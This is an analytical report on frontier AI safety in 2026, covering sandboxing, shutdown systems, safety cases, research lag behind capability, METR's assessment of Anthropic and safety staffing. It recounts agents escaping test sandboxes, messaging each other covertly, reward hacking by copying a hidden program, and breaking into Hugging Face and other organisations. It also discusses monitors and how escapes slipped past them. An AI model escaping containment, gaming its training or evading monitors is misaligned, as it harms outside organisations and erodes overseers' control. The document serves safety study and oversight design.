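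OpenAI now trains its frontier models on computer clusters with no live internet access. It runs the models in sandboxes with few privileges, inside virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer. To test this arrangement, OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should not be able to reach.

Nobody has a good single measure of how strong a sandbox is. Testers can record the failed escape attempts and the effort behind them, but one overlooked flaw may be enough for an escape. The work requires engineers who understand networks, cloud computing and access rights, and it is ongoing because other staff keep changing the systems. Outside testers help too. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in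 October, three months after the company had begun to strengthen it.

### Protecting the weights

If someone steals a model's weights, they can run it on their own computers, where the developer's filters, monitors and account checks don't apply. They can also train the model to stop refusing. Most other safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

OpenAI lists encryption of checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in its training, as a protection for Astra. An encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key, so the staff who manage keys and access rights matter as much as the encryption. A company can test its protection by hiring people to attempt a theft and recording how far they get. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra gives no results from such a test, so an outsider can't tell whether the protection would stop a criminal group or a government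 intelligence service.

### Stopping a model and repairing the fault

When the other safeguards fail, staff have to stop the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes Control Room, a system that lets OpenAI halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so research teams don't each have to write their own.

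The 35 seconds start when someone gives the command, but staff also have to know where the model is running. OpenAI took much longer after the Hugging Face intrusion. It received an alert on 19 July and soon began stopping the tests involved. By 23 July, its staff had reported that every task using the responsible family of models had shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. A shutdown drill should therefore check the company's list of running models as well as its stop button.

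Repair takes longer because staff have to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a careful repair. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that their tests had not caught. They paused access and restored it, still limited, only after they had turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks.

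A repair can also remove one way of causing harm without changing the behaviour behind it. On 26 June, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests took control of a shared service for downloading software, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

### How long companies took to notice

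The outage came a week before the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a cyber test in which agents were exchanging messages, but the people on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

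Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face about login credentials they had found while looking into an alert of their own. Two of these matched credentials from Hugging Face's investigation, which showed that the intruders were probably OpenAI's agents.

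Anthropic had similar trouble. Its Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports how quickly the monitors caught it.

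| Incident | Began | Company recognised it | Made public | General cause | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | Agents looked outside an isolated test for answers | 9 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Misconfigured tests | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet in training | 20 September | 20 September | Late September | Network misconfiguration | 15 minutes |

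The nine days are only part of the delay in the Hugging Face case. The intrusion began 14 days after the June alert and more than six weeks after staff first saw an agent get onto the internet. OpenAI's tools had detected a problem, and its staff had found the messages, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp their importance. More sensors alone would not have fixed this, because someone still had to connect the alerts, recognise the danger and have clear authority to stop the tests.

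OpenAI's later changes deal with both problems. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can pause or restart a model. It also expanded its monitoring system and replayed the July records through it. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if staff had then taken the full half hour to decide, they could have prevented the intrusion.

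The replay probably makes the system look better than it is. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the replay tested them on behaviour that staff already knew about. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still in progress. That is much faster than nine days, but it is only one case, and the comparison would not include any escape that the monitors missed.

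Many incidents may have gone unnoticed at the time. Singh reports that by 23 October OpenAI, which was reviewing its models' past activity, had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion itself. For harm to outsiders, the most useful figure may be how long the affected organisation waits for a warning it can act on.

OpenAI is also the main source of information about the missed warnings. Fortune (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent report can't establish why staff did not act in May and June.

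### Why the failures began in test environments

Both companies' models caused harm during tests meant to improve safety, mainly because a capability evaluation has to remove some safeguards. A model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a hacking test even if it is highly skilled, so OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

But OpenAI had also left out safeguards that a fair test could have kept. Isolation and monitoring don't have to lower a model's score if they interfere only when the model leaves its task. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The model also lacked the instructions about staying within bounds that products normally include. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later test, the normal instructions and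 product software could reduce attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

The tests also gave agents a strong reason to look elsewhere for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. Some agents spent enormous effort on problems that may not have had a solution, and they had no good way to give up.

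Training had made this behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but instead gained access to it, copied it and received a high score, so the training algorithm reinforced what the agent had done. OpenAI found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. That model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the shared software service to exchange messages and reach the internet. The model had thus learned behaviour from a fault in its training environment, and repairing the service could not remove that behaviour.

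Researchers had good reason to give their test systems some outside connections, since many tasks need extra software, but they had designed the controls for less capable models. Staff may also run internal models before they have finished checking how the models behave, so a company that protects its laboratory less well than its products has its weakest safeguards around some of its least understood models.

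OpenAI has since put independent network controls around high-risk work and extended monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. New models must pass an alignment test before staff can use them. OpenAI is expanding its use of training scores that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

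OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents these changes as work for every stage of training, and Help Net Security reports that they caused significant expense and delays. Many research tasks, including some safety research, had to wait for secure environments. OpenAI gave safety work priority, which seems right, since a long interruption would have slowed the search for better safeguards.

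### A safety case for a training run

With so many safeguards, a company needs a way to judge whether they are sufficient together. A safety case sets out the argument that they are, so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. These cases usually concern whether a system is safe to put into use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

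OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records that nobody can alter. An alarm should alert a person and pause the run automatically.

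The table applies these ideas to an imaginary training run. The main claim is that continuing the run for another month is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company. This claim covers one model, which has tools but no live internet access, and does not cover internal use or release.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misconduct | People and AI agents have reviewed the tasks; the scoring penalises attempts to exploit the test environment | Reviewers may not recognise a new way of cheating |
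| The model cannot leave its sandbox | Red-teamers and recent versions of the model have tried and failed | Unknown flaws may remain, and the model gets more capable during the run |
| Monitors would catch an escape quickly | They flagged planted and replayed misconduct within 30 minutes | A model might conceal its reasoning or do something the tests did not include |
| Staff could stop the model before it does serious harm | Timed drills succeeded by day and at night | A fast attack might finish before staff reach a decision |

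The company can use the gaps to decide what to do next. It could, for example, repeat the sandbox tests every week with the newest version of the model, and stop the run if any test succeeds. It also needs to assign each gap to a named person, who must either close it or explain why the run can continue anyway.

The sub-claims support the main claim best when they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model seriously tries to escape during the month, a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that staff fail to notice and stop an escaped model in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance (1 in 2,000) of an uncontrolled escape. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding monitors. If staff would miss half of the successful escapes, the chance rises to 0.25% (1 in 400). Nobody can estimate these probabilities well yet,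 so a reviewer should look for shared weaknesses before trusting a very small number.

A case like this might have helped in June 2026. OpenAI could not have honestly claimed that its sandboxes prevented internet access, because staff had already seen an agent get around the restriction. A reviewer asking for evidence might have reported this to someone who could stop the tests. But the people writing the case would have needed to hear what the team had seen, and the company's internal communication was one of the things that failed.

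Outsiders can test parts of such an argument too. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims concern the model's behaviour and whether people could detect it, so the company needs separate evidence that a sandbox can contain a model and that staff can stop it in time.

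The danger is that a company decides to continue a run and then writes a document to justify it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that even OpenAI's full proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice. That seems fair. The exercise would be more credible if the company stated in advance which results would stop the run, since it is much harder to explain away a failed test after promising to act on it.

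## How far research lags behind development and release

A company that spends months securing one model may train several others in the meantime. Whether safety research keeps up depends on how fast capability grows and how fast scientists can respond to a warning.

### How early a warning has to come

If a capability doubles every T months and a response takes R months, the capability grows during the response by a factor of

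2^(R/T)

The warning has to come while the capability is still at least a factor of 2^(R/T) below the threshold, where R/T is the number of times the capability doubles during one response.

The table applies the formula to three of the published doubling times, assuming that a response takes six months and that a safeguard becomes necessary when a model's time horizon reaches 167 hours, or one working month.

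| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon at which the warning must come |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 88 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 59 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 40 hours |

If progress becomes twice as fast, twice as many doublings occur while scientists are responding, which squares the growth factor over that period, so a factor of 1.9 becomes 3.6. Scientists can restore the old factor only by halving their response time.

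The figures that Faisal relayed in November imply that models will reach a one-month horizon in about 7.4 months, so a six-month response would finish only about six weeks early. But the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two. If the true horizon is now 80 hours rather than 40, models will reach one month in less than four months, and the safeguard will be about two months late. To allow for this error, a company would have to start work when the estimate reached 26 hours, and the strongest models have apparently already passed that level.

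### How long responses have taken

Six months is only an assumption. Published cases show how long parts of a response took, though they come from different organisations and don't all measure the same thing. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took twelve weeks from the start of work to publication. The last column of the table converts each time into doublings, using a doubling time of four months.

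| Part of the response | Case | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of a model's behaviour | Apollo Research, on GPT-6 Astra | 3 days | 0.02 |
| Standard capability tests | METR's time-horizon measurements | At least 1 to 2 weeks | About 0.1 |
| Stronger safeguards for a suspected danger | OpenAI, before it rated Astra Critical | More than 3 weeks | 0.2 |
| Assessment of a whole company | METR, at Anthropic | 12 weeks | 0.7 |
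| Securing internal systems | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face intrusion | More than 3 months | More than 0.7 |
| Harder capability tests | METR, from its May warning about long tasks to its next results | About 6 months | 1.5 |

Response time depends heavily on which tests and safeguards already exist. If scientists have a suitable test and a safeguard they can strengthen, they might need two weeks for testing and three or four for the safeguard. Capability would grow by about a quarter in that time. If they first have to spend six months developing harder tests, the response takes more than seven months and capability grows by a factor of about 3.5. Preparing tests in advance therefore saves far more time than running them faster.

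A fast response can be inadequate. Apollo's three days with Astra yielded little evidence about the model's alignment, and after OpenAI's three-day repair in July, its agents still had another way to get onto the internet. A company can shorten R by skipping checks, which improves the calculated result but makes the model less safe. R should therefore include the time it takes to show that the safeguard works.

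### The pace of new models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Its later data, which run to September 2026, show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because the best score rises by a roughly steady number of points each year, the safety margin is a number of points rather than a ratio. If a response takes six months, the warning has to come 7 or 8 points below the threshold. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released about a year apart, differ by 17 points.

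On this measure, progress has been fast but steady, with no clear sign of a further speed-up in 2026. However, the index can include only models that outsiders can test.

Companies finish models well before the public sees them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Only the first three responses in the table are short enough to fit into the month or two between these models. METR's own assessment began after the first model had finished training, and two more probably finished before the assessment ended.

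A company's staff can use a model internally before outsiders test it, so a test just before release may come too late to prevent harms that start inside the company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow progress down. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate project, in which six METR staff received employee-level access in October.

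Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, counts of code its staff produced, and internal surveys. METR also saw how much the company spent on running AI agents, according to the extracts that thezvi reproduces. METR interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data.

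Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. The majority would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR considers the company's benchmark gains over the past year equal to those of the previous two years.

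METR was confident that Anthropic had not accelerated its progress by increasing its training compute more quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. A company's pace of progress can therefore double without AI alone having doubled it, which matters for any threshold that counts only AI's contribution.

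Human researchers still direct the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

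Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and a person's gain is not the same as the company's. Both figures can also be right. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. The whole project is then only about 1.8 times as fast.

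Other estimates fall between these extremes. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of the code, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, so measures of speed or volume are likely to exaggerate progress.

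METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration could be Anthropic catching up, which would help explain why Epoch's industry-wide figures look steadier. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and more automation could speed up research further.

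How early a warning must come depends heavily on the true acceleration. Under the illustrative assumption that time horizons used to double every 196 days and sped up by the same factor as the index, they would grow 2.3-fold during a six-month response if that factor is 1.3, 3.6-fold if it is 2, and 6.9-fold if it is 3.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

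Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

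This is a good reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold, say, the overall size of an effect. Outsiders cannot see which kind of information Anthropic removed. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. That may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

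### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI performs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

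The index records who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. This assumes that the work is done in sequence and that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would then have to come from AI helping people with the remaining work, which fits METR's finding that assistance currently matters more than autonomy.

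Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Six months of growth from a very low starting point is weak evidence for this forecast, since AI probably took over the easiest tasks first.

Anthropic's published estimates of its acceleration rose quickly during the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These figures use overlapping data, so they do not independently confirm each other, but they show how much the estimate can change within weeks when newer models are included.

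On 5 November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its scaling policy. Anthropic's assessment of its own thresholds matters because METR's staff already had doubts about it.

### A warning that came after the fact

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

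METR's review appeared 113 days after 15 July, which is slightly more than one doubling if capability doubles every 3.6 months. Outsiders who relied on the review would not have learned that the early-warning threshold might have been crossed until capability had roughly doubled again. The delay did not necessarily make anyone less safe, because Anthropic had its own data throughout and an early-warning threshold should come well before the danger.

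METR had identified part of the problem in an earlier review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. It found that Anthropic had concentrated on AI fully automating research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before that point. METR thought the employee survey behind the argument provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

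By November, METR's main finding was acceleration without full automation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. Based on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Whether the gap is widening

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the common worry about AI outrunning safety research as a "capability-control gap":

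G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems at time t to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor, limit and stop those systems. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control.

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the difference, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as conceptual shorthand. They also point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. Conversely, a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

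The ratio R/T, response time divided by capability doubling time, has no units because both are times. It has to refer to one harm and one kind of response, but it can show whether research is falling further behind. Suppose a response takes six months and capability doubles every six months, giving a ratio of 1. If a year later the response takes four months and capability doubles every three, the ratio is 1.33, so research has fallen further behind even though it has become faster.

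Whether the gap between research and capability is narrowing seems to depend on the kind of work. It has probably narrowed for detection, at least for the kinds of escape that monitors catch, because OpenAI took nine days to recognise an escape in July but 15 minutes in September, and capability grew much more slowly than that. Measurement seems to have fallen further behind, since METR needed about half a year to produce results from harder tasks. A model's chain of thought has also become less informative, as the comparison between Astra and Sol showed.

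Some safeguards can also grow without many more people. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents worked at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect, and a second system reviewed their records afterwards. The first monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached a human reviewer. If each case took two hours, two or three full-time staff could handle them all.

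The number of cases people review suggests that oversight may not need one person per agent. But that number depends on the company's threshold for review, and it doesn't show how many serious cases the monitors missed. If the number of agents doubles and their conduct stays the same, the number of urgent cases should double too, and so should each reviewer's workload unless the company adds staff or passes fewer cases to people.

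AI could shorten response times just as it speeds up development. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven work. This suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers were handing over at least as much of their work to AI as their colleagues were. If AI halves both R and T, their ratio stays the same.

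Some parts of a response won't speed up much, however. The laboratory trial with novices needed eight weeks because it takes time for cells to grow and people to learn. If the doubling time falls from six months to three, AI will progress twice as far during a trial of the same length. Tests involving people and decisions by committees are likely to fall behind first, even if AI writes all the software for the safeguards.

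The gap between research and release seems to be widening for measurement of the strongest models, and probably for outside review, but this is unproven for technical safeguards as a whole.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful new data would be the dates of each company's responses to serious warnings. For each warning, a company could record when its staff received it, when somebody decided what to do, when the safeguard went into use and when an independent tester confirmed that it worked. Dividing the total time from warning to confirmation by the doubling time of the relevant capability would give R/T. A steady rise in R/T over several similar cases would be good evidence that research was falling behind, and a steady fall would be good evidence against it. Companies would have to include unsuccessful repairs, or the average response time would look too short.

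Measures of detection should cover accuracy as well as speed. Testers who did not build the monitor could plant new kinds of misconduct every few months and report what share it caught, how quickly, and with how many hours of human review. If that share held steady as the number of agents grew and review hours stayed flat, safeguards would be scaling without more staff. A falling share would mean that the workload stayed low because reviewers were seeing less of the problem.

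To find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as development, a company could randomly assign comparable tasks from both fields to staff with and without AI agents. It could measure the time until the work is finished and checked, since people tend to overestimate the speedup in surveys. Suppose AI made development tasks twice as fast but safety tasks only 1.3 times as fast. A six-month response time (R) would fall to about 4.6 months, while a four-month doubling time (T) would fall to two, so R/T would rise from 1.5 to 2.3.

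## The researchers: skills, numbers and training

Responding to an emerging AI risk requires people who can build harder tests, work out what unclear results mean, and repair safeguards. Few people can do more than one or two of these jobs well, so how fast scientists can respond depends partly on how many suitable people there are and how quickly newcomers can learn the work.

### The skills a team needs

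| Skill | What it is for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Getting a model's full ability out of it in tests; building filters and monitors | A badly configured tool makes a dangerous model look harmless |
| Experimental design and statistics | Choosing sample sizes and comparison groups; stating margins of error | A trial is too small to detect the effect it was meant to find |
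| Biology and cyber expertise | Judging whether a model's answers would work in practice | Testers mistake a plausible answer for a correct one |
| Threat modelling | Working out which steps towards a harm AI makes easier | The team tests whatever is easiest to test |
| Security engineering | Containing agents during tests; protecting a model's weights | An agent gets out of the test and attacks a real company |
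| Forecasting | Estimating when a safeguard will be needed | Work on the safeguard starts too late |
| Writing for decision-makers | Telling managers and officials what a result means and how certain it is | The right person receives a warning and does not see why it matters |

Job advertisements show which of these skills an employer is willing to pay for. In 2026, METR was mainly looking for people to run and improve its evaluations, a job that it said depends much more on software engineering and on getting research done than on research science (METR, 2026). It also wanted an engineer to manage the cloud computers that run its tests. The engineer would keep many thousands of isolated programs running at once, enforce network restrictions and control which staff can use which systems. Applicants needed at least eight years' experience with cloud computing, but familiarity with AI safety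 was only a bonus, so a good engineer from another industry, such as banking, could have qualified.

Senior jobs require more judgement. In 2024, METR advertised for a team leader who could weigh how informative an evaluation would be against the effort of building and running it. In late 2025, it sought a research lead with a record of well-designed experiments and writing that does not overstate results. METR (2026) also expects technical staff to tell leaders about risks early. This takes technical skill as much as social skill, because staff have to recognise which of many odd results are worth a manager's time.

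METR concentrates on autonomous AI, so its job advertisements contain little about biology. In 2024, it listed knowledge of cybersecurity, cybercrime and fraud as a bonus. But a team that tests whether AI could help someone make biological weapons needs biology specialists from the start, because a programmer can't tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

Such a team needs a statistician just as early. The laboratory trial with novices was large enough for the success rates that Hong and colleagues expected, but only about 6% of participants succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group, over four times as many as took part. A small pilot might have revealed the low success rate before the main trial.

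### How many researchers there are

AI companies don't publish how many people work on safety, so the available figures come from outsiders. One list, compiled in September 2025, gives about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in 67 active organisations, plus about 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. Its compiler looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess.

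The total is probably too low. The compiler could easily miss people at large companies who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, while the list had 30. When the compiler updated the list, the estimates for earlier years also rose. Another reader inferred from this that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. However, the list also included one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, which inflated the total.

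The field's growth rate is even less certain. A curve fitted to the list gives 21% a year for technical researchers, but it assumes that every organisation has always been as large as it is now, which inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower. The same compiler counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022. That count doubled in three years, which is growth of 26% a year, but part of the increase comes from organisations that the older count left out.

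In March 2026, a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint published a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety work, which included preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. But it could not find staff who say nothing online about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number who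 work on reducing risks. None of the three companies gave an alternative figure.

The companies may well be right, but even if Glass.ai found only a third of the real number, safety staff would still make up only about 10% of the workforce. It would help if the companies published their own counts and defined who was included, such as everyone who spends at least half their time testing or safeguarding models.

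The two counts can't be added together, because they overlap and define safety work differently. Both are small compared with the wider field of AI research. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that 25,677 people wrote papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI research conference. Many of them are students or work on AI only part of the time, so this isn't a count of full-time staff. But it does suggest that far more people could learn safety work than currently do it.

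### METR has money but not enough people

Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that a shortage of people, rather than money, was the main limit on its work. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider article, reports that METR had 35 staff and that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. In April, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* had described METR as a 30-person organisation. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

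METR's finances support her claim. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Simplify puts its contributions for all of 2024 at $13.6 million. Even if METR paid all 35 people the top advertised salary of $503,116, the new money would cover their salaries for about four years. It has other costs, such as paying people to attempt its test tasks, but it can clearly afford to hire.

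METR's salaries have risen quickly. In 2024, it offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. By December 2025, it was advertising for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* at $250,000 to $450,000 and offering a $21,000 bonus for referring someone. The 2026 range for technical staff starts at $285,548, and METR is willing to pay exceptional researchers much more than the maximum. The bottom of the range has risen by about 80% in two years, though the jobs are not identical.

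Rising pay is a sign of a shortage, but there may still be qualified people to recruit. Many probably work at AI companies, which give their staff shares as well as salaries. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's salaries are close to the companies' but come without equity. He thinks more company staff would move if there were clear regulation. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing, which Newsroom America mentions, gives its staff a stronger reason to stay, although those who have already sold some shares can more easily afford to leave.

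METR's hiring standards also contribute to the shortage. Its *Careers* page describes a process that can include a coding test, a take-home test, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. METR could fill its vacancies sooner by accepting weaker candidates, but those hires would need more supervision from staff who are already too busy. Being this selective seems reasonable for an organisation whose main product is trustworthy measurement.

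Demand for the same people is likely to grow. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that lawmakers in several places want outside organisations to audit AI companies, but too few people have the skills. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If each evaluation took one team twelve weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, three a year at each of five companies would take 180 weeks of work, or about four teams. With eight people per team, that is 32 people, nearly as many as METR employs.

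Evaluators would get faster with practice, and not every evaluation needs to be as broad as METR's. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for such audits, told Irwin that the work would be very intensive but not insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill that would have the government do some evaluations while independent organisations build up their staff. This transition makes sense because a law can create demand for auditors much faster than anyone can train them.

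### Many applicants, few supervisors

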